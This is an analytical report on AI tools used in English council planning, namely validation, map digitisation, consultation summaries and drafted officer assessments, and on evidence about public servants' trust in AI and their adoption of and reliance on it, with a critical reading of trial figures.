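A couple who want to extend their house send the council a form and drawings, usually online. The council first validates the application, which means checking that it is complete, and then tells the neighbours, who normally have 21 days to comment. A planning officer looks up the policies and restrictions that apply to the house, checks its planning history and often visits the site. The officer reads the comments, weighs the couple's wishes against the effects on others, and writes a report recommending approval, approval with conditions or refusal.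 A senior colleague usually signs off the decision, though councillors on a planning committee decide a small number of cases.

AI can now help at most of these stages. Valon, a commercial platform, checks applications for completeness. Extract turns old maps and legal orders into data that officers can search. PlanAI summarises public comments, though its trials covered comments on plans and guidance, not on individual houses. PlanAssist helps officers process most of a householder application and drafts the assessment.

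### Checking that an application is complete

Milton Keynes City Council tested Valon from October to December 2025. According to the Local Government Association's *Milton Keynes City Council and Valon*, officers reported validating applications 60% to 80% faster, with the largest savings on complex cases. The public planning register also showed shorter waits.

| Stage | Before | By the end of the pilot | Change |
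|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt to validation | 15.8 days | 7.6 days | −52% |
| Validation to decision | 53.1 days | 43.2 days | −19% |

The second improvement was in the stage after validation, so faster validation can't directly explain it. Valon also summarises comments and searches for earlier decisions, so it may have helped at that stage too. But staffing or the mix of applications could have changed over the same months, and the Association describes no comparison group.

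The council estimated that Valon could free about 1,360 officer hours a year. This assumes an 80% saving, the top of the range that officers reported. At 60%, the same calculation gives 1,020 hours.

Several officers began using Valon daily, the pilot group chose to continue with it afterwards, and the council bought a one-year licence. The council now wants to connect Valon to its main planning system to reduce the manual steps officers carry out between the two. This is good evidence of adoption, at least among the staff the council picked for the pilot. The Association gives no figures on how often Valon passed an incomplete application or whether officers noticed.

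Some validation work may become unnecessary even without AI. *Data-driven development management* (2026), a blog post by MHCLG Digital at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), explains that applicants enter information in different formats and officers have to chase whatever is missing or unclear. The ministry is consulting until 30 December 2026 on a compulsory data standard for applications. If the standard works, AI will be able to save less time on validation.

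### Turning old maps into data

Before assessing the extension, the officer needs to know which restrictions cover the house, many of which are recorded only in scanned documents. Extract handles three kinds of restriction. A conservation area protects the character of a historic neighbourhood. An Article 4 direction removes the right to make certain changes without applying for permission. A tree preservation order protects particular trees or groups of trees. The government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) built Extract with the ministry and opened it to every English council on 4 June 2026, according to i.AI's page *Building better planning*.

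Extract finds the map in a document, works out where it belongs on a modern map, traces the marked boundaries or trees, and converts them to coordinates. This takes about two minutes on average. The user then checks each part against the original and corrects it.

i.AI's own study, *Extract evaluation*, is the most detailed published test of any of the four tools. The team did user research with more than 30 planning authorities and ran Extract on 413 documents for which people had already made digital records by hand.

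For conservation areas and Article 4 directions, a draft counted as good if its boundary overlapped the hand-drawn one by at least 80%, measured as the area inside both boundaries divided by the area inside either. Suppose a conservation area is a rectangle 450 metres wide, and Extract draws it at the right size but 50 metres too far east. The two shapes share a width of 400 metres and together span 500, so the overlap is 80% and the draft counts as good, even though it leaves out a 50-metre strip of houses on the west side and wrongly includes one on the east.

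To pass, a draft tree preservation order had to map at least 80% of the trees and groups of trees close to their correct locations. A single tree had to be within 10 metres, which could still put it in a neighbour's garden, and a group had to have at least 30% overlap with the correct area. The evaluators chose these thresholds to identify drafts that need only minor edits, not drafts that are ready to publish.

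| Document type | Number tested | Drafts expected to be good | Good in all three test runs | Poor in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation areas | 211 | 81–89% | 79% | 12% |
| Article 4 directions | 80 | 40–58% | 39% | 42% |
| Tree preservation orders | 122 | 58–72% | 56% | 26% |
| All | 413 | 59–72% | 64% | 22% |

Extract did best on conservation areas partly because most of those documents were recent appraisals with modern maps. Article 4 directions are often older, and some cover open land with few of the landmarks that Extract uses to place a map. Conservation areas made up half of the test documents but are a small part of the remaining work, since councils have already published most of them. Tree preservation orders account for more than 90% of the records still missing from the national planning data platform, by the evaluation's estimates. A council working through its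 backlog should therefore expect results closer to those for tree preservation orders.

For the remaining 14% of documents, Extract produced a good draft on some runs and a poor one on others. Running it again could help, but only if the user recognises that the first draft is poor.

Extract correctly recorded the date a tree preservation order was made in 93% of cases, compared with 66% for the manual records. The manual records were less accurate mainly because people had often left the field blank.

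The evaluators concluded that Extract needs users to correct its drafts and is not suitable as a fully automated tool. Users took 5 to 20 minutes to check and correct a good draft, while making a record by hand takes between 15 minutes and two hours. The evaluators therefore estimated that good drafts save 60% to 80% of the time. They had no timings for poor drafts and assumed that these saved no time, which is probably too pessimistic. Overall, they estimated that Extract cuts the time spent creating records by 40% to 55%. They had low confidence in these estimates because they had observed only a few users, in test conditions.

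For a council with about 600 documents, the estimate is 260 hours of work instead of 515. The council would save these 255 hours only once, when it digitises the whole collection. Larter and Thacker (2026) mistakenly present this as an annual saving in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, an article for the AI company Google DeepMind.

In its June 2026 press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, the government also made the larger claim that Extract would "slash" the estimated 250,000 hours a year that officers spend checking such documents by hand. The evaluation did not test this. A one-off saving of 255 hours at each of the 348 authorities it counted would total about 89,000 hours. Searchable records should save more time in later years, but nobody has measured how much. In 2025, the law firm Browne Jacobson doubted that Extract alone would reduce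 planning delays much.

MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2026) describes trust in the tool's output as central to the project and says officers confirm each record's accuracy before anyone uses it. But the evaluators tested the tool's drafts rather than the records users approved, so how many errors users missed is unknown. Some errors will be easy to miss, such as trees left out of a draft. The tool is expected to include every tree and group in 90% to 97% of tree preservation orders. England has about 200,000 orders, so between 6,000 and 20,000 drafts would have at least one omission for users to find.

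### Summarising what residents write

A consultation on a local plan can bring in thousands of comments. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves two councils, developed PlanAI with the University of Liverpool. PlanAI is a language model trained on 15 years of local consultation data. It sorts parts of each response by policy or topic, then summarises the responses on each. In its first trial, PlanAI summarised three consultations on guidance documents in 16 minutes, a job that took 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026).

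The comparison covers summarising only. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) says that planners will still read each submission when they respond to it and make decisions. This is an important safeguard because a planner who reads the originals can spot an objection that the summary left out. It also means the total time saved is much smaller than the headline suggests.

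The ministry then paid for tests in Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%, but some authorities needed two to three weeks to redact responses, format data and produce usable results. If that preparation took one person two weeks, or about 74 hours, a tool that cut summarising time by 90% would save time overall only on consultations that take more than 82 hours to summarise by hand. This is a rough estimate because councils may have to redact responses anyway and should get faster with practice.

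Officers checked whether the summaries properly captured what people had written. In Greenwich, which had 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, they found that PlanAI had linked some comments to the wrong policies, particularly where policies overlapped. Some reports on themes also failed at first to distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few. In its account, the ministry doesn't say how common these errors were or how many important points the summaries missed.

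The authorities' main advice to others was to involve data protection staff early, give policies clear and distinct names, warn colleagues that preparation takes time, and plan for officers to check several drafts. Catherine McRory, a principal planning officer in Greenwich, called PlanAI "a powerful support tool" but said it was no replacement for officers' expertise.

The ministry says PlanAI gives an impartial account of all responses and doesn't weigh one view against another. But reporting how many people raised each issue won't necessarily ensure that planners notice a serious objection raised by only a few people, such as the wheelchair users' objection in the earlier town centre example.

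A related tool in Greater Cambridge partly addresses this problem. It summarises each comment as the resident submits it, and the resident can correct the summary before it goes to the councils. Residents are well placed to notice what a summary of their own comment has missed, but a later summary of hundreds of comments could still leave out their point.

### Drafting the officer's assessment

Unlike the other tools, PlanAssist recommends a decision. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty developed it with the government under an £8.2 million contract. It was originally called Augmented Planning Decisions. Planners helped judge the bidders' working prototypes before the government chose a supplier.

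The tool gathers information about a site on one screen and highlights gaps. It lists relevant policies with citations, gives a provisional view on whether the proposal complies with them, and picks out the main objections from neighbours' letters. It then drafts the officer's report, including reasons and proposed conditions. According to Faculty's *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, the tool recommends accepting the application, accepting it with conditions or declining it. Officers can add to the recommendation, amend it or overrule it.

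The ministry has repeatedly said that officers will stay in charge. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes the officer as "the key decision maker" and says the tool handles the administrative work around the decision. MHCLG Digital promises that officers will still weigh competing considerations and the effects on people's homes. Larter and Thacker add that officers review every line the tool generates.

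This description understates what the draft contains. Suppose an extension would give a family a needed bedroom but darken the neighbour's kitchen. A draft that recommends approval, with reasons, already gives the bedroom more weight than the light. The officer can change that judgement but starts from it.

Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing the tool in May 2026. The ministry said in June that it would decide at the end of the summer whether to extend the tests to nine more authorities, depending on whether the tool showed clear benefits. By early November the government was expanding the tool to 12 more authorities, according to GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026).

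The best-known result comes from PlanAssist's developer. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that PlanAssist cut the time needed to assess householder applications by up to 58%. That is the largest saving, and the typical saving could be much smaller. It is also unclear from this figure alone whether the 58% came from one council, one kind of application or a few practised users. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published an evaluation of PlanAssist like the one it published for Extract.

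A 58% cut in assessment time would also not necessarily cut a homeowner's wait by 58%. The government wants to halve the average wait from eight weeks to four. If an officer spends five hours on an application during those eight weeks, a 58% cut would save almost three hours, but the application spends most of the eight weeks waiting for neighbours' comments or for the officer to reach it. The wait could fall sharply if the officer's workload is the main cause of delay, because the officer could assess more than twice as many applications in the same time, but the tool will make little difference if the delay comes from consultation or a specialist's late reply.

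The 21-day comment period also limits how far the wait can fall. A four-week decision would leave about one week for all the work after comments close. The ministry's long-term goal is "near instant" processing of routine decisions, but under the present rules only the work before and after the comment period could be that fast, unless the council decided before hearing from the neighbours.

Faster handling of householder applications may also free less time for housing developments than the government implies. Householder applications make up 69% of all applications by i.AI's count, but the ministry's blog describes them as around 70% of a planning officer's workload. A loft conversion takes much less work to assess than a housing estate, so householder applications probably take up a smaller share of officers' time.

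### Why a draft assessment is harder to check than a map

An officer can check the boundary in Extract's draft by comparing it with the original map. The officer can check the policies PlanAssist cites in a similar way, but no document in the file shows whether the loss of light to the neighbour's kitchen is acceptable. Checking PlanAssist's conclusion on that point properly would take much of the time the tool is meant to save.

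An officer who sees a recommendation before forming a view may anchor on it, as doctors did in the experiments described earlier. The council's records won't show whether the officer agreed with the recommendation or deferred to it.

Errors can also become harder to catch as they pass from one tool to another. Suppose Extract leaves a protected oak out of a digital record and the user doesn't notice. Later, a homeowner nearby applies to build an extension over the tree's roots. PlanAssist checks applications against tree preservation orders (Blake, 2026, *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*). If it relies on the incomplete record, it will give no warning, and the planning officer will have little reason to open the original order. A site visit might reveal the oak, but not that it has legal protection.

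### What the trials left unmeasured

The table compares what the published accounts of the four tools contain.

| Tool | Reported time saving | Accuracy of the AI's output | Agreement or overrides | Errors left after officers' checks | Evidence of officers' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract | 40–55% of the time to create records (estimate) | 59–72% of drafts need only minor edits | No figure | No figure | General statements |
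| Valon | 60–80% of validation time (officers' reports) | No figure | No figure | No figure | Continued voluntary use |
| PlanAI | About 90% of summarising time | Some wrong policy links, no rate | No figure | No figure | Comments from individual officers |
| PlanAssist | Up to 58% of assessment time (developer's figure) | No figure | No figure | No figure | Favourable comments reported by the ministry |

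None of the accounts includes appeal results either. It is too early for PlanAssist to have any, because a homeowner has 12 weeks to appeal against a refusal and must then wait for a decision. Even when results are available, they will reveal little about wrong approvals.

The ministry reports that planners who tested PlanAssist thought it improved job satisfaction as well as efficiency. This is encouraging for adoption, but it doesn't show whether the planners trust the tool's advice.

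A council could easily measure how often an AI tool agrees with its planning officers, but it could also misread the result. If the council approves 90 of every 100 householder applications, a program that recommended approval every time would agree with the council's officers 90% of the time without assessing any drawings. The council would learn more from the applications it refuses and from those where the tool's recommendation was wrong.

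Wrong recommendations may be rare, so a small trial can't measure precisely how well officers catch them. If PlanAssist were wrong in 2% of cases, a trial of 500 applications would contain about ten errors. If officers caught seven of them, their true success rate could plausibly be between 35% and 93%. A larger trial would narrow that range, as would a test in which researchers add errors to practice cases.

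PlanAssist may already collect some of the necessary data. Larter and Thacker say the prototype records its work at every step to create an audit trail. By comparing each draft with the officer's final report, the ministry could count overrides and see which passages officers rewrote. The ministry would still need an independent check of drafts that officers left unchanged.

Barnet, Camden and Dorset may also be unusual, because they volunteered, and volunteers probably have more enthusiastic managers or better digital systems. The ministry says it chose the three councils to cover different planning environments and computer systems. That variety helps to show whether the software works in different places, but not how it would perform in a short-staffed office that did not want it. The early testers also worked closely with the developers, who expected to change the tool significantly during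 the trial. Officers who receive a finished version in 2027 may get better software but less help in learning its weaknesses.

### Criticism and replies

Some planners and councillors worry more about who will notice a mistake than about speed. New rules on planning committees came into force in England at the end of October 2026. Quinn (2026), writing for Liberal Democrat councillors in *Campaign Pack*, criticises the rules for "vastly limiting" the rights of councillors and residents to influence decisions. The complaint isn't about AI, but councillors are losing some of their power to question decisions just as officers are gaining a tool that drafts their recommendations.

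The government argues that the committee rules will speed up small applications and that a qualified officer will review and approve every AI assessment. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides appeals, calls human control the "golden rule" of its AI guidance. These replies clarify who is responsible for the decision but don't resolve the concern about undetected mistakes, because the trials have not shown how many errors officers catch when they review a draft.

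Professional bodies have been broadly welcoming, but their support for automated recommendations is less clear than the June press release might suggest. The Planning Officers Society called Extract "a game changing tool", and the association of directors who run council planning services praised digital innovation in general. Neither specifically endorsed having AI recommend whether to approve an application. Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, welcomed the experiment in the ministry's blog post but called oversight by architects and planners "critical".

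There is less evidence about residents' views. The ministry acknowledges that the public has concerns about AI in public services, and the University of Liverpool held focus groups with residents while developing PlanAI. In Greater Cambridge's latest local plan consultation, about 5% of respondents chose not to have AI summarise their comments, and staff analysed those responses by hand. This suggests that most respondents didn't object strongly to AI summaries, though some may not have noticed the option. It is weak evidence of how they would feel about AI drafting the decision on a neighbour's extension. Homeowners who want to build may also disagree with their neighbours about using AI to speed up approvals, because faster approval mainly benefits the homeowner.

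In *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs*, the London Assembly announced in November 2026 that its planning committee of elected members would continue investigating AI in the capital's planning offices. The committee could usefully ask Barnet and Camden how often officers overruled PlanAssist, and how often those decisions turned out to be right.

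## Does trust determine whether government staff use AI?

An AI tool can affect a government decision only after managers have permitted or bought it, a staff member has opened it, and that person has followed its advice. The first two steps are adoption and the last is reliance. Distrust can prevent any of these steps, but so can a lack of money, a blocked website or a lack of time.

Suppose a council handles 1,000 planning applications a year and gives an AI tool to a pilot team that handles 300 of them. The team opens the tool for 180 applications and follows its advice on 144. If the team followed every recommendation it read, the tool would influence another 36 decisions, some of them for the worse. If instead the whole office had the tool and behaved like the pilot team, the tool would influence another 336. In this office, lack of access limits the tool's influence far more than lack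 of trust does. Trust might matter more in an office where everyone had the tool but few opened it.

### Models of technology acceptance

Most research on why staff use new software builds on the technology acceptance model. Fred Davis, an information systems researcher, set out its main measures in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). Perceived usefulness is a person's belief that the software will improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is their belief that using it will take little effort. In the model, both beliefs shape people's intention to use the software, which leads to actual use, and software that seems easier to use also seems more useful.

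Researchers usually test the model by asking people how much they agree with statements about each belief, then calculating how well the answers predict intention or use. Davis surveyed 112 IBM employees in Canada about an email system and a text editor. Their ratings of the software's usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much they said they used it, compared with 0.45 for their ratings of its ease of use.

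In *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (2003), Venkatesh, Morris, Davis and Davis combined eight models into one with four main factors. Performance expectancy and effort expectancy closely resemble Davis's two beliefs. Social influence, or whether people who matter to the user think he or she should use the software, affected intention only where use was compulsory. Facilitating conditions, such as training and technical support, affect use directly. The combined model explained about 70% of the variation in intentions to use the software.

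Neither model includes trust as a main factor. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub added it in a 2003 study of online shopping, where customers risked losing money to a seller they had never met. Trust in the seller predicted both how useful customers found the website and whether they intended to use it. Researchers have since added trust to surveys about AI in much the same way.

A strong link between trust and intention in such a survey is weak evidence that trust leads to use. People who are enthusiastic about AI tend to agree that it is trustworthy and useful, and that they intend to use it. If enthusiasm accounts for half of the variation in answers about trust and half of the variation in answers about intention, the two sets of answers will have a correlation of 0.5, even if trust has no effect on intention.

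People's reports of their own use can also be wrong. In 1995, Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo compared voice mail users' reports of their use with computer records and found that the two were only weakly related. A better study would measure trust first and then count how often people opened the tool over the following months.

### Using AI without trusting it

A Scottish survey from November 2026 found that many public servants use AI without trusting it much. Futurescot, a publication covering public-sector technology, put 63 questions to 130 people from the Scottish Government, councils, the health service, the emergency services, education and charities. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that three-quarters used their organisation's approved AI tools and 52% used them at least weekly. Yet respondents rated their trust in AI at an average of only 4.5 out of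 10, and 89% distrusted it because of its tendency to make things up.

Twenty respondents had access to approved tools but chose not to use them. Their trust averaged 1.7, which means that the other 110 respondents averaged about 5.0. Of those 110, 98 used approved tools, and their average must have been between about 4.4 and 5.6, whatever scores the other 12 gave. The users therefore had moderate trust in AI on average, while those who chose not to use it had very little. Very low trust may keep people from using AI at all, while moderate trust is enough for many to use it regularly.

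The survey can't show that the 20 people avoided AI because they distrusted it. Sixteen of them said that AI was largely hype or that its risks outweighed its benefits. Two-thirds of all respondents worried about AI's environmental footprint. Someone who objects to the electricity AI consumes might refuse to use it and also give it a trust score of 1, without having any opinion on its accuracy.

As in the surveys of architects, people with strong views on AI were probably more likely to answer. Unless Futurescot chose respondents at random, which trade publications rarely do, the percentages are less accurate for Scotland's public workforce than for the 130 people surveyed. The contrast between users and non-users is more informative than the overall level of use, but only 20 respondents were non-users.

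### Why moderate trust can be enough

People don't need to trust a tool much if they can check its work quickly. Suppose a member of staff checks every draft and rewrites the bad ones from scratch. If checking catches every error, using the tool saves time on average whenever:

chance that the draft is good > time to check it / time to do the job by hand

Meeting notes might take 30 minutes to write by hand and five minutes to check if AI drafts them, so the tool is worth using if more than 17% of its drafts are good. An assessment of how an extension would affect a neighbour's light might take an hour to write by hand and 50 minutes to check properly, so more than 83% of the drafts must be good. The threshold is higher if checking misses some errors and those errors could harm someone. The same person could therefore sensibly use AI for meeting notes but not for assessments.

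Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, behaved in roughly this way when they tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. DWP (2026) reports that 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. They could usually judge these notes from their own knowledge of the meeting, but were more cautious when it drew on the internet or dealt with unfamiliar material. One interviewee was reluctant to give Copilot "my full trust" but would have been "gutted" to lose it.

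Convenience matters too. Of the 98 Scottish respondents who used approved tools, 94 used Copilot, which comes with software that many public bodies already have. Some said their employers blocked every other AI tool on work devices. Copilot's wide use therefore doesn't show that respondents trusted it more than its competitors.

Staff can also leave a tool unused for reasons other than distrust. Some DWP users forgot Copilot was available or were too busy to experiment with it, and others preferred their own expertise for tasks they knew well. Copilot also handled complex spreadsheets poorly, so people who worked mainly in Excel had less reason to use it.

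### What the Copilot trials found

The British government ran a large Copilot trial across 12 organisations in late 2024, and two of the participating departments published their own evaluations. The assistants available in late 2026 are much more capable, so the time savings below are out of date, but they still show how the measurement method affects the result.

| Evaluation | Staff with licences | Main evidence | Reported time saving |
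|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 | 7,115 users' own estimates | 26 minutes a day |
| DWP | 3,549 | Survey of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 | Diaries from 300 licence holders | From 1.3 hours saved per drafted document to 0.6 hours lost per scheduling task |

The 26-minute figure comes from Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). People who used Copilot more were probably more likely to answer the experiment's survey. Only 2% of those who answered had never used it, whereas computer records show that about 20% of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. The result depends a lot on who replied. If everyone who didn't answer saved no time, the average across all 20,000 licences would be about nine minutes, although that assumption is too pessimistic.

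DWP's estimate is lower partly because its analysts compared users with similar staff who had no licence. When DWP asked users how much time they saved, 30% said more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30 minutes. Averaged using the Government Digital Service's method, these answers come to about 37 minutes, nearly twice the 19 minutes from the comparison. The questions differed, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap. The comparison also has weaknesses, because users volunteered for licences or were nominated by colleagues, and DWP had no measurements from before the trial. Participants in Australia's government trial also nominated themselves, as the Digital Transformation Agency acknowledged.

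The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) counted time as lost if someone discarded Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. In a small test with two or three people in each group, Copilot users summarised reports more accurately than non-users and took about 13 minutes instead of 42. But they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel.

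The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive, but the evaluators had collected little data on this, so the finding is only weak evidence that productivity stayed the same. Some staff used the time for more strategic work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk.

This trial also came close to testing whether enthusiasm explains the favourable results. The department gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff, and the two groups reported similar satisfaction. But only about 18% of the random group returned a usable diary, compared with about 35% of the volunteers. Staff who disliked Copilot or never opened it may have been less likely to return one.

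### Access and the growth of AI use

AI use in the British civil service grew quickly after these trials. The think tank Re:State surveyed 1,747 civil servants in 2026, and its report *Why we should listen to the civil servants* (2026) says that 82% used AI, up from 30% a year earlier. The share of users who relied only on tools their employer provided rose from 41% to 62%, so this group grew from about 12% of all respondents to 51%. That growth accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase in AI use.

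Wider access to approved tools therefore explains most of the growth better than a sudden rise in trust does. DWP, for example, gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025. Better models and growing familiarity probably helped too, and the surveys may have reached different kinds of people in the two years.

A survey of a whole workforce also produces lower figures than a trial with volunteers. The Civil Service People Survey first included questions about AI in autumn 2025 (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*). Only 27% of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. The 26 minutes a day reported in the Copilot trial would be more than two hours a week.

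Use was lower in New Zealand, where 33% of public servants had ever used AI for work and 14% used it regularly, according to the Public Service Commission's 2025 census. In the United States, the training organisation InnovateUS collected more than 106,000 responses from public-sector workers before they took its courses, and 51% had never used generative AI (Blake, 2026, *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports*). This figure probably overstates inexperience in the wider workforce, because beginners have more reason to take a course.

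Among the Americans surveyed who had never used generative AI, 19% were unsure whether their employer allowed it. These unsure non-users made up about one in ten of all respondents. Some of them might start using AI if a manager told them they could, even if their trust in it didn't change.

### Drafting and decision support

Nearly all of this evidence is about drafting, summarising and searching. Staff in the Copilot trials mostly used it for meeting notes, emails and documents, and DWP did not include jobcentre staff in its trial. The time savings are therefore weak evidence of whether officials would follow AI advice on who should receive a benefit or planning permission. O'Sullivan reports that Scottish staff were willing to let AI draft a letter but far less willing to give it power over decisions about people's benefits or care.

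The two kinds of work overlap when a draft contains a judgement. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* describes a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court. The worker had no training in AI and did not notice that ChatGPT's text understated signs of danger. The worker used ChatGPT as a writing aid, but the court relies on such reports to decide how to protect a child.

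A manager who sees staff using Copilot every day can't assume they would accept a tool that recommends decisions. AI may still influence decisions even when staff use it "only for drafting".

### How organisations affect adoption

Trust can also affect whether an organisation introduces a tool at all. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people in five countries who built, bought or managed machine-learning systems for tax agencies, police forces, justice ministries and other public bodies. The interviews took place in late 2016, so they concern predictive models much older than today's chatbots. Most interviewees described how managers and front-line staff reacted, which is less direct evidence than asking those people.

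Several teams chose simpler models than they could have built because managers supported systems they could understand. A contractor predicting knife crime by gang members cut a model's variables from 18,000 to eight, partly so the police could see how it worked. A tax analyst said clients often lost faith in a model that left out their favourite warning signs, even before looking at its results. Winning managers' trust helped these projects go ahead but did not necessarily produce the most accurate tool.

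In the interviews, officials' reactions also depended on how a tool changed their job. One police force used predictions to direct both helicopter pilots and motorcycle officers. The motorcycle officers enjoyed going from one likely suspect to the next, but the pilots were reluctant because they were used to choosing their own route. Their reluctance may have had more to do with losing control than with doubting the predictions. Another force showed its officers several predicted locations and let them choose, hoping this would encourage them to use the system.

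Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) found a similar contrast between whole organisations when they compared how police in Berlin and Amsterdam used software that forecast where crime was likely. In Berlin, its use went with tighter control from above, which the researchers called an "algorithmic cage". In Amsterdam, it left more room for professional judgement, and they called this an "algorithmic colleague". According to Université Laval's summary of the study, *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*, earlier debate had concentrated on the technology and neglected how organisations work. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, used Berlin's police as an example of an organisation that automates the work of professionals.

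Like override logs, counts of how often patrols went to the predicted areas would not measure how much officers trusted the forecasts. The two police forces also differed in ways other than management, so it is unclear how much of the contrast was due to management.

According to the American Planning Association's *Public-Sector AI Use*, many public agencies suffer from "pilot paralysis", running numerous small experiments that never expand because they lack funding. Veale and colleagues' interviewees described staffing as another obstacle. A police district that adopts a crime map needs qualified people to turn it into patrols, and some districts gave this job to unqualified staff. Similarly, a council that copies another's planning software would need officers with time to check its output.

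Councils may delay buying an AI tool out of prudence, because they lack evidence about how it was built and where it is likely to fail. In a Cambridge workshop for council staff working on AI projects, participants said they struggled to find this information for commercial systems. ai@cam's *What does it take for local government to use AI well?* (2026) suggests common requirements for suppliers and shared testing.

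Poor data can also make a tool misleading. After a tip-off, one police force investigated human trafficking at car washes, and its model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. Security checks cause further delay, and a Scottish Government employee described getting approval as "painful". Even after approval, unclear rules can discourage staff from using a tool. Some licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade used Copilot less because they worried about entering sensitive information. Research published by CDDO (2025), the British government's central digital office, found that civil servants outside digital jobs needed clear, consistent guidance.

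### Would raising trust raise adoption?

Using AI may build trust as well as result from it, so persuading the 20 abstainers in the Scottish survey to trust AI would not necessarily lead them to use it. The Department for Business and Trade found that people tended to use Copilot more as the pilot went on, even if they had been sceptical at first. At DWP, 50% of users recalled being extremely interested in getting a licence, while 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. These answers concern interest, not trust, and users gave both near the end of the trial, so they may have misremembered how they first felt. Still, the answers suggest that some people become keener on a tool by using it.

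If experience builds trust, an office could persuade more sceptics by giving them an hour to try the tool on their own work than by telling them it is reliable. DWP staff often became interested after watching a colleague use Copilot. One interviewee said two colleagues applied for licences after a demonstration. The demonstration may have increased their trust in Copilot, but it also showed them what the tool was for, and either could have led them to apply.

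Pressure from employers also affects whether staff use AI. An official who must use a tool to file a report will use it even if they don't trust it. Such compulsion seems fairly uncommon in Britain. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, which covered all sectors, only 25% of workers who used AI said they did so because their employer made them. Milder pressure is probably more common. Several DWP users said their manager was the main reason they applied for a licence, and some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used Copilot less when their manager was hesitant about it.

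Some staff use AI tools their employer has not approved. In the Scottish survey, 21% of respondents used personal AI tools for work at least occasionally. Among those who said their organisation's rules were clear, the figure was almost one in five, so clearer rules alone may not reduce this use much. A council manager said ChatGPT and Claude were more effective than the approved tool for some research and writing. An office that tracked only use of the approved tool could mistake staff who prefer a better AI system for staff who distrust AI.

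Two-thirds of officials in one British survey wanted to be more involved in shaping how their organisation introduces AI (Markson, 2026, *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says*). Involving them could increase adoption by building trust or by producing tools that fit the work better. Earlier planning software often failed to fit the work, and more trust in its forecasts would not have fixed that.

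An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would measure how much a few hundred officials trust an AI tool, then give them all the tool and the same permission to use it. They would show credible evidence of the tool's accuracy on local cases to a random half of the officials. If that evidence raised trust and computer records showed more use over the next six months, trust would probably be part of the cause. If trust rose but use did not, the office could look instead at whether the tool suits the work. The Department for Business and Trade had a good opportunity to study whether use affects trust, because it gave some Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff. But it did not measure their attitudes beforehand, so nobody can tell how much using Copilot changed their trust in it.

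## Which designs and training improve reliance?

To improve how officials use AI advice, a remedy must help them accept more right advice and reject more wrong advice, not just persuade them to open the tool. In the earlier example of 100 planning applications, the officer switched to the AI's answer in 12 of the 20 cases where only the AI was right and kept their own in 7 of the 10 where only the officer was right, ending with 79 correct decisions. Suppose a training course makes the officer more trusting, so they switch in 14 of the 20 but keep their own answer in only 5 of the 10. The total is still 79. If the course instead taught the officer to recognise the AI's typical mistakes, they might switch in 14 and keep their own answer in 8. That would make 82 correct decisions, more than the officer (70) or the AI (80) would make alone.

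### How often do people and AI do better together?

That result is uncommon in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

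| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task made the largest difference. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust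 the AI. If so, some offices would improve reliance most by having officers who know the work well.

Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Dividing up the work looked more promising, but only three of the experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance.

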